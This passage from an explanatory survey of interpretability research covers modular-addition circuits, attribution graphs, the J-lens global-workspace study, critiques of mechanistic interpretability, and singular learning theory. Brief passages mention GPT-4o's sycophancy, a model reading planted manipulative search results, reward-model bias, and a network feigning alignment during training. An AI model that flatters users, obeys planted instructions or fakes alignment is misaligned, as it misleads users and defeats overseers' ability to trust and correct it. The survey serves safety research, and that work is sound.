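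Scaling laws describe loss but don't explain what produces it. The induction bump is one of the few changes in a language model's loss curve that researchers can trace to a particular mechanism.

### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a much more complete account of a small transformer that does modular addition. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum was 113 or more. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network had one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

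Networks trained on this task show a strange behavior called grokking. This network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on most of the pairs held out of training. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. The method is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. Each number n becomes an angle of n × 360/7 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle that belongs to 2. And 5 + 4 is 9, or 7 + 2. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

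cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here w is the angle for one step. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The numbers 1 and 3 are next to 2 on the circle, so they get fairly high scores too. The network deals with this by repeating the calculation with every angle multiplied by a whole number k, called the frequency, which gives each number different neighbors. For 5 + 4 the scores are:

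| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The real network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it used only one frequency for the 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With these five, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

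Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with less than 0.55 percent of its size left over. Sines and cosines of w(a + b) accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the MLP activations along the corresponding directions. Deleting the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's logits with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the loss on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

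The account also explained grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and with those five taken out. Both changed steadily well before the jump in accuracy, revealing gradual learning that accuracy alone did not show. The network had first memorized the training pairs and then gradually built the circular algorithm alongside the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized answers acted as noise that spoiled the general algorithm's results. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed them.

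### Whether other networks learn the same circuit

The evidence that similar circuits recur in different networks is mixed. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, also solve modular addition with a small number of frequencies. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work had found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers and, in simple MLP networks, about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Changing the training settings could also produce a qualitatively different circuit. The same paper looks for similarity at a more abstract level, in an algorithm that different circuits carry out in different ways.

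Other operations are harder to analyze. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that not every modular operation has a known formula to compare a network against, so it relies on statistical signs of progress instead. The network uses fewer frequencies as it groks, and in multiplication its weights come to favor either sines or cosines.

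The newest work on modular addition tries to derive the circuit from the training process. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes theoretically how two-layer networks compute the answer, why gradient descent produces these frequencies from random starting weights, and how grokking follows. Researchers described a mechanism in 2023, and three years later they had an argument for why training should produce it. This is a small example of what Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics will do for interpretability. However, people already knew an exact mathematical solution to modular addition, and they have none for most of what a language model does.

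### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to study larger models. Researchers build a replacement model by replacing the MLPs with a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing activations at one point, it predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, using a small number of active features. A feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer. For a given prompt, researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the final logits, and show the results in a diagram called an attribution graph.

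In one example, Anthropic's researchers asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the logit of "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights another result, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

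The Anthropic team estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The replacement model takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can't show why a head drew information from one word rather than another, which is the most important thing to know about an induction head. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce enters the graph as an error term that nobody can interpret. The replacement model could also reach the right answer by a different mechanism than the original model, so researchers need to check a graph by intervening on the original, as the team did in the Dallas example.

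### The global workspace paper

In July 2026 Anthropic published a large study with a different method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model likely to say a particular word at some later point. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J, and scored every word in the vocabulary by

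scores = W · norm(Jh)

Here h is the activation under study, norm rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to produce logits. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of slopes. It gives a ranked list of words for any activation. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few of the lens's word directions can reproduce, and it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance.

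Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

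Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the "spider" swap does not change the answer directly, through overlap with the direction for "8". They also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, although this part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

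The swaps did not affect every behavior. When the model was given a Spanish passage, changing "Spanish" to "French" made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the J-space matters for reporting a fact or using it in a new way, while practiced skills bypass it. In support of this, deleting the most active J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions.

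Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes the tool look more reliable than the full results do. In its example, replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In a systematic test with sixteen kinds of question, swapping concepts this way worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens, particularly with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may differ from those for the corresponding words.

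### Outside checks

Anthropic also published invited responses to the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it from a shared workspace to many specialized systems. In their first draft, they noted that the theory predicts a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which the paper had not yet shown, and they suggested how to test for it.

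In an experiment along these lines in the final paper, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of two country names, such as 60 percent one and 40 percent the other. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. The experiment could have contradicted a prediction about a language model that came from a theory in another field, but the result supported it. The result doesn't show that Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. They also list differences between the model and the brain, including the model's lack of clearly separate modules and recurrent loops.

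Nanda, who now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He says he replicated the core claims, but the results were mixed. Swaps between languages worked, and swapping a word the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. For two-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, which is the pattern a skeptic would expect. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and he thinks the cause may be his team's errors or a weaker model. He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling, though he had expected to find one and is less sure of its detailed properties.

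A failed replication with several possible causes is hard to learn much from, but it is useful that somebody tried within weeks, on another company's model. The method also needs little enough data for others to try it, since Nanda's team built its lens with only 25 prompts.

### The trouble with features

Interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of a "feature", their basic unit of analysis. Some use the word for a property of the input, some for a direction in the activations, and some for whatever a sparse autoencoder learns. These definitions are not equivalent, because an autoencoder may learn a direction that matches no property anyone can name.

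The features also depend on the dictionary. If researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad entry for legal language may split into separate entries for contracts, statutes and court rulings. Nobody has an independent way to tell which version the network "really" uses. A different penalty λ can also change the entries. Two teams could therefore explain the same output with different sets of parts, and both explanations could pass some causal tests.

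The J-lens uses the model's vocabulary instead of training a dictionary, but that choice also limits what the lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. Nanda and his students found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" scored highly on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. When they steered the activations away from these tokens, the model was less likely to recognize a pun. But deleting the tokens' directions had very little effect, and Nanda calls the results preliminary. He suspects that models with English vocabularies have something similar, which the lens can't show because no single English token expresses it.

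Biologists have faced a similar difficulty. They still argue about how to define a species, and the meaning of "gene" has changed several times. They found out how inheritance works anyway, because different methods kept leading them to the same physical structures. Interpretability has some agreement of this kind. In the workspace study, for example, directions that the team obtained by averaging activations took effect in the same layers as those from the lens. The field will need much more agreement like this before the choice of dictionary stops mattering.

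### Hendrycks's objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the whole approach is mistaken. Large networks are complex systems, with countless weak connections among many parts, and scientists don't usually understand such systems by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, but the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model should have been able to do it. Any short explanation will therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

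They support this with several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a network's decision, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but it worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

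The most damaging example is the sparse autoencoder, because so much recent work had relied on it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving this research lower priority after weak results. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott overstate this change when they first present it as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability in general, because the disappointing results they go on to describe concern sparse autoencoders. Nanda, whose team is at DeepMind, calls these tools useful but limited and plans to try the J-lens on the company's Gemini models.

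The argument from size is sound against the hope for a short and complete explanation of a large model, but not against partial explanations. Kepler's laws leave out nearly everything about a planet and still give its position. The weather comparison is also weaker evidence than Hendrycks and Hiscott want, because meteorologists do work from mechanisms, such as the pressure differences that drive winds. Meteorologists chose a level at which the mechanisms are manageable, and interpretability researchers tried to do the same when they moved from single neurons to features.

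Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favor representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress those patterns. The entries of a sparse autoencoder and the directions of the J-lens are also patterns across many neurons, and researchers use them in much the same way. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to trace how these patterns affect one another. The workspace paper, which appeared after their article, mostly doesn't trace these effects either. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model uses from finding the algorithm that computes them, and he says the J-lens does the first. Judged by whether researchers have found the algorithm, the work on modular addition is still a far more complete success than any work on a large model.

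### Potts's replies

Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability, answers several such complaints in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). One is that large networks are too complex to understand. He replies that people built them, that they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists aren't put off by living things, which are harder to understand. This is encouraging but doesn't settle much, because a system we can inspect may still be too complicated to summarize.

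He has a stronger reply to the charge that the field produces nothing useful. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for examining image classifiers to design a better one, and the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to transformers. These cases contradict Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent", at least for engineering.

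On safety, however, Potts largely agrees with the critics. He cites the version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem by observing the model's behavior rather than by studying its circuits, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the written instructions. Potts wants interpretability research to grow, but in August 2025 he wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to, and he advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". The workspace paper has since reported uses in safety audits, although Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false alarms.

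### A science of particular mechanisms

If a science must have general laws, neither interpretability nor physiology qualifies. Nobody can calculate which circuits a new model will contain. In physiology, William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit, partly by tying off vessels and observing which side swelled. He had no general theory of organisms, but his claim was precise enough for others to check.

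In the best circuit work, researchers propose a mechanism, predict what an intervention will do, and test the prediction. For example, if they replace a network's representation of a spider with that of an ant, the number of legs it gives should change to 6, and it does. Such results help researchers explain and control a network's behavior, which scaling laws mostly do not. But they cover only small parts of that behavior, and often hold only some of the time. This suggests that the explanations are missing something important, as a physiologist would assume of an account of the heart that held in only 40 percent of animals.

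Interpretability is also further from a general theory than modern biology is. Evolution explains why related species have similar organs, so a biologist knows what to expect in an animal that nobody has dissected. Outside toy tasks such as modular addition, interpretability has no comparable explanation for why one network's circuits should appear in another.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

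For years many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer entire networks. Someone who fully understood a model might be able to confirm that it had no hidden aims. Nanda once shared this hope, and his work on modular addition came about as close to achieving it as anyone's has. But in a 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Amodei remains more hopeful and wants something like an MRI scanner for AI.

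Pragmatists ask only whether a method helps with a particular task, and they compare it with simpler methods. They take the failure of sparse autoencoders against a baseline as a reason to use something else for that task, and care less about whether the features were "real". Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful at the beginning of an investigation, when a model has done something odd and nobody knows why. In one of the paper's examples, the lens showed words such as "injection" and "fake" while the model read search results that someone had planted to manipulate it. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation himself. An investigator could then test the explanation by other means, so an occasional false alarm would do little harm.

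Potts would also rely on behavioral tests in the near term. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would hire large teams to attack it to find its weaknesses. He would invest in interpretability too, because he expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

The two camps need different things from the same tools. A researcher looking for ideas can use a tool that shows only some of a model's concepts, but one trying to rule out a dangerous goal needs to know what the tool fails to show, and nobody can currently measure that.

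## Developmental interpretability: how structure forms during training

Some interpretability researchers want to study neural networks as biologists study organs in an embryo, by watching them form. A trained model's structure is hard to understand all at once, but it develops gradually, and each part may be easier to recognize when it first appears. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares training to the development of a zebrafish embryo, whose cells specialize through a series of splits. Ten two-way splits can produce 1,024 kinds of cell, but someone following a single cell has to understand only ten splits.

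Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet have led much of this work, largely through Timaeus, an AI safety research organization. They call the approach developmental interpretability. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same results.

### Degenerate landscapes

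In the smallest network discussed earlier, two weights in a row, u and v, multiply the input by uv. If the network should multiply by 6, any pair whose product is 6 is a solution, such as u = 2 and v = 3 or u = 1 and v = 6. The lowest points of the loss landscape therefore form a curve instead of a single point, and mathematicians call such a landscape degenerate. Large networks have many other sources of degeneracy. For example, if a ReLU neuron's output is always zero, the weights that carry it to the next layer can take any value.

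The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how degenerate the landscape is around a particular solution. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and call their volume V. As ε shrinks, V shrinks too, and leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor it does so as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

With a single weight x and a loss of x², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In the network that multiplies by uv, the settings within ε of the minimum form a strip along the curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is again 1/2. λ would be 1 if the data fixed both weights separately.

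A model with d weights has a λ of d/2 when the data determines all of them, and each free direction lowers λ. We can therefore think of λ as the effective number of constraints, or as the complexity of the solution. Two networks of the same size can have very different values of λ.

### Why simple solutions give way to complex ones

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, which does not settle on one setting of the weights. It starts with a probability for every setting and multiplies each one by how well that setting predicted the data. After n samples, the factor for a setting with average loss L is e^(−nL). A region of weight space therefore gains probability if its loss is low, and it also gains if it contains many good settings. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's best still matter after n samples, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's total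 probability is then proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region. The region with the lowest free energy has most of the probability. Suppose region A contains a simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while region B contains a more accurate but more complex one with a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 60.

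| Samples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,453 |
| 54,500 | 5,559 | 5,559 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,691 |

A is more probable at first, and B becomes more probable at about 54,500 samples. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 53,500 samples the odds are about 12,000 to 1 in favor of A, and at 55,500 they are about 6,600 to 1 in favor of B. Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition.

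The advantage of a lower loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n. With enough data, any improvement in loss therefore outweighs any fixed amount of extra complexity, but a smaller improvement needs more data. If B's loss were 0.095, it would not take over until about 117,000 samples. The theory thus predicts that learning passes through a series of solutions, from crude and simple to accurate and complex, with sharp changes between them.

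The same quantity determines how well a Bayesian learner does on new data. The learner's expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n. Classical statistics has d/2 in place of λ, which implies that a network with billions of weights should do very poorly on new data unless it is trained on far more samples than it has weights. Hoogland attributes the success of such networks to their highly degenerate solutions, which make λ much smaller than d/2.

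### The first experiments

Researchers first tested these ideas on the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that can arrange features in two dimensions as the corners of a regular polygon. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that Bayesian learning and gradient descent both jumped between such arrangements, and that estimates of λ changed suddenly when they did. The gradient descent result was useful because the theory covers only Bayesian learning.

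In a larger network, nobody can calculate λ exactly. Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that starts from the trained weights and wanders around them at random. Each step also includes a push toward lower loss and a pull back toward the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the settings visited − loss at the trained weights)

where β controls how strongly the wandering favors low loss. In a very degenerate landscape there are many directions in which the weights can move without harm, so the average loss stays low and so does the estimate.

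In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They marked the end of a stage wherever λ leveled off, then looked for what the model had learned during each stage.

| Training steps | What the language model learned | Evidence |
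|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token usually follows the current one | Its predictions came closest to the real frequencies of token pairs around the end of this stage |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on these sequences fell, and deleting the information about word order began to do harm |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first part of the induction circuit | Two heads in the first layer attended more and more to the previous token |
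| 8,500–17,000 | The rest of the induction circuit | Two heads in the second layer began to match repeated patterns, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that they could find | |

The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its context. It also went through five stages. It first learned to guess zero every time, the best guess for a model that ignores the examples, and then learned to use them. During the next two stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Researchers again identified no change in the final stage.

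This method can detect a change before anyone knows what to look for. Nanda and colleagues could track the hidden progress of their modular addition network only after they had worked out its trigonometric algorithm. In the regression experiment, λ showed clear boundaries that simpler measures of curvature did not. Training runs with different random starting weights went through similar stages.

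However, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they knew where the boundaries were, and a network changes so much during training that a determined search will usually find something. The match with the induction circuit is the most convincing, since Olsson and colleagues had already found that circuit by other means. Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as two case studies and preliminary evidence, and they did not show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

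Complexity, as measured by the estimate of λ, did not always grow during training. It fell while the first part of the induction circuit formed, and again in the regression model's third and fourth stages. In that model, many weights in the normalization layers had dropped to zero, which would free other weights to vary. The formula allows for a fall, because a lower λ at the same loss reduces the free energy. But it does not explain why a network becomes simpler at one point in training and more complex at another, which Hoogland and colleagues call an open problem.

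### Susceptibilities

A single number for a whole network says little about which part of it has changed. More recent work therefore relies on susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced for language models. The term comes from physics, where it can mean how much a material's magnetization changes in response to a magnetic field. In a neural network, it means how much some property φ would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular example:

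χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the loss on that example and L is the average loss on all the data. The covariance is over the weight settings that a random search visits near the trained network. Suppose φ is the loss on closing brackets, and the nearby settings that do well on a piece of code also tend to do well on closing brackets. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, so more code like it should reduce the loss on closing brackets. Researchers can make this prediction without retraining the network.

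In a transformer with 3 million parameters, Baker and colleagues calculated how strongly each attention head was connected in this way to different tokens of text. They then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table, without having to specify the induction circuit beforehand. Hoogland reports that the second-strongest pattern separated the heads of that circuit from the rest, and that the tokens behind this pattern were mostly repetitions of earlier text.

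Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They grouped tokens by their susceptibilities and obtained 510 interpretable clusters, of which 50.8 percent matched features from sparse autoencoders. It is unclear whether the rest went unmatched because of a flaw in the clusters or in the autoencoders. The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured them in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

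### Shaping a network through its data

If researchers know how each training example affects a network's structure, they can work backward from the structure they want to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026) call this patterning. They treat the susceptibilities as a matrix that turns a small change in the data into a change in the network's properties, and they use its approximate inverse to find the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. In a small language model, they made the induction circuit form earlier or later by giving some training text more weight. They also studied small networks that could learn either of two algorithms for checking whether parentheses balance, and they could choose which one a network learned by aiming for a different λ.

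The largest test so far involved a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that reinforcement learning can favor the better ones. Such models tend to give high scores to long, heavily formatted answers, whether or not they are right. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove this bias from a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They calculated a weight for each of the 74,508 pairs of answers in its training data and retrained the model on the reweighted pairs. Where the weight was negative, as it was for about 5 percent of the pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

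They measured the result on RM-Bench, a test in which the model has to pick the better of two answers. In the easy comparisons the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one, and in the hard comparisons it is the plainer one. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Type of question | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 |
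| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 77.3 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 | 52.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 73.6 | 42.4 | 56.6 |

The bias seems to be gone in chat, since the model now does equally well on both kinds of comparison, but it did not change in code. On safety questions that a chatbot should answer, the bias reversed, and the model did much better when the right answer was the plainer one. Wang and colleagues traced this reversal to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and an experiment with those pairs supported their explanation. A second version, with a separate target for each type of question, gained less on the hard comparisons (10.2 points instead of 14.2) but lost much less on the easy ones.

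This is real control over a trained model, and it did more than penalize length, since a reweighting based on length alone did far worse. The weights also carried over to 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family, and partly to a model from another family. But Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they chose the strength of the intervention by trying several values. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on another benchmark, which they had also consulted when making these choices. Earlier work that suppressed formatting features with a sparse autoencoder had achieved similar gains on other reward models.

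In three years the method has gone from toy networks to a model of 9 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than the largest language models. The detailed maps of internal structure come from models of 3 million and 14 million parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where one could estimate λ for individual layers to detect changes that do not yet show in a system's actions.

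### What the program hopes to do for alignment

Hoogland argues that nearly every alignment technique in use is an ordinary deep learning technique with different data. On this view, the data determines the structure a network acquires, and that structure determines what the network does in new situations. The loss is a poor guide to the structure, because two networks can reach the same loss by different means. His most worrying example is a network that behaves well in training only because it is pretending to be aligned. He hopes such a network would differ from an honest one in the geometry of the loss landscape around it, even if their losses were the same.

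In the free energy formula, two solutions with the same loss have the same nL, so more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler one. With a million samples and a difference of 2 in λ, the odds in favor of the simpler solution are (10⁶)², or a trillion to one. So if the behavior developers intend is slightly more complex than some unintended rule that fits the training data equally well, a Bayesian learner will almost certainly end up with the unintended rule. To prevent this, developers would need data on which the two solutions have different losses, and the program aims to help them find it.

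Some evidence suggests that geometry can distinguish systems that behave alike. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) examined 38,019 simple automata that all gave the right answers on the same set of test strings. In some of them, accepted and rejected strings passed through entirely separate internal states, while in others the paths overlapped. Susceptibilities grouped most of the machines with fully separate paths into one large cluster. This is a cleaner test than any language model allows because the internal workings of every automaton are known exactly, but the automata are also vastly simpler.

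λ by itself could not do the job, because two networks with different goals may be equally complex. Susceptibilities provide many numbers for each network and so have a better chance. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the broader question as an open problem. It asks which measurements distinguish the different solutions that training can reach, including any with deceptive tendencies, and it suggests the loss and λ as candidates.

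The program now has considerable funding. In 2026 Murfet and other Timaeus researchers joined members of UK AISI's alignment team to form a new organization, Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its first funder has committed $108 million and may provide another $52 million, depending on hiring and computing needs.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

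Developers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows a single path through weight space and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. The n in the formula is the number of samples, whereas the stages in Hoogland's experiments unfold over training steps. One can also explain why stages occur without Watanabe's theory. The network with weights u and v learns strong patterns suddenly, and before weak ones, because the two weights multiply each other.

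The program's leaders concede much of this. Hoogland says that treating gradient descent as Bayesian learning leaves a gap, and Wang and Murfet state that their reasoning assumes gradient descent finds the solutions that Bayesian learning favors. They respond by deriving predictions from the Bayesian model and checking them on networks trained in the ordinary way. The predictions held for the toy model of superposition. They also largely held for the reward model, where Wang and colleagues calculated the new weights from a Bayesian approximation and then retrained the model by the usual methods. These successes make the approximation more credible as a tool, but they do not show that free energy governs how a large model develops.

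### How much data the theory needs

Another objection is that the free energy formula is exact only in the limit as n grows while the number of weights stays fixed. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee its accuracy grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights, so no developer will ever have enough. The worst case may not be typical, but the formula can also fail in ordinary cases.

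For a linear network learning many patterns of different strengths, the formula works when every pattern is either absent or strong enough to detect clearly. Detecting a pattern of strength s clearly takes many more than 1/s² samples, which means well over 100 for a strength of 0.1 and well over a million for 0.001. If the strengths fall off gradually, as they often seem to in the weight matrices of real networks, some will always be near the limit of detection, and the formula will give the wrong free energy for any realistic amount of data. In modular addition, a different approximation treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution. It has predicted the behavior of wide networks well without relying on any particular degenerate solution.

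Critics who make this argument can still value the experiments. The equation for susceptibilities follows from the definition of Bayesian updating, so it holds for any landscape, degenerate or not. The tools might therefore keep working even if singular learning theory turned out to be the wrong explanation for their success. But such a failure of the theory would weaken the claim that deep learning has found its equivalent of statistical mechanics.

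### Checking the estimates in a larger model

The estimates of λ depend on how well the random search explores the landscape. Baker and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their method, but they did not expect major obstacles in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran into several in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a study of how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, learned to match brackets. They used interventions to find a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs, then compared it with the landscape's geometry at 154 points in training.

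Under standard settings, the random search moved each weight by several times its usual size, which changed the model's predictions, so the search no longer measured the neighborhood of the trained network. When Ji and colleagues strengthened the pull toward the starting point enough to prevent this, the pull largely determined the result, whatever the loss. They solved this by allowing only settings that left the predictions almost unchanged. Within that region, nearly everything they measured came from ordinary curvature, and degeneracy added only tiny corrections.

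In theory, the estimate should also settle at a fixed value of λ as nβ increases. In Pythia-1B it kept growing, by a factor of about 16 for each hundredfold increase in nβ over the range tested. This happened because the model's directions of curvature ranged continuously from steep to nearly flat, with no gap between the constrained and the free ones. This is the same difficulty as with the linear network whose patterns fade gradually, and it suggests that a large model may not have a well-defined λ at any scale researchers can measure.

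The geometry had some connection with the circuit. At the end of training, Ji and colleagues found that deleting a component tended to have a larger effect if its estimated λ was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Changes in a component's curvature during training also correlated with changes in its importance, at 0.51. But the correlation was nearly the same, 0.50, when they compared the component's curvature with the typical change in importance across the whole model, so most of the agreement reflected a trend that all the components shared. Other measures were more specific to each component, and Ji and colleagues remain optimistic about combining the two approaches. They tested only one model on one artificial task.

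These results make it harder to interpret the earlier stages. In the small regression model, estimates of λ showed boundaries that curvature did not. Either the estimates captured true degeneracy, or the random search strayed far enough to measure something else that changes during training. If the second explanation is right, the stages could still be meaningful, but the quantity marking them would not be the one in Watanabe's formula.

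### The distance to goals

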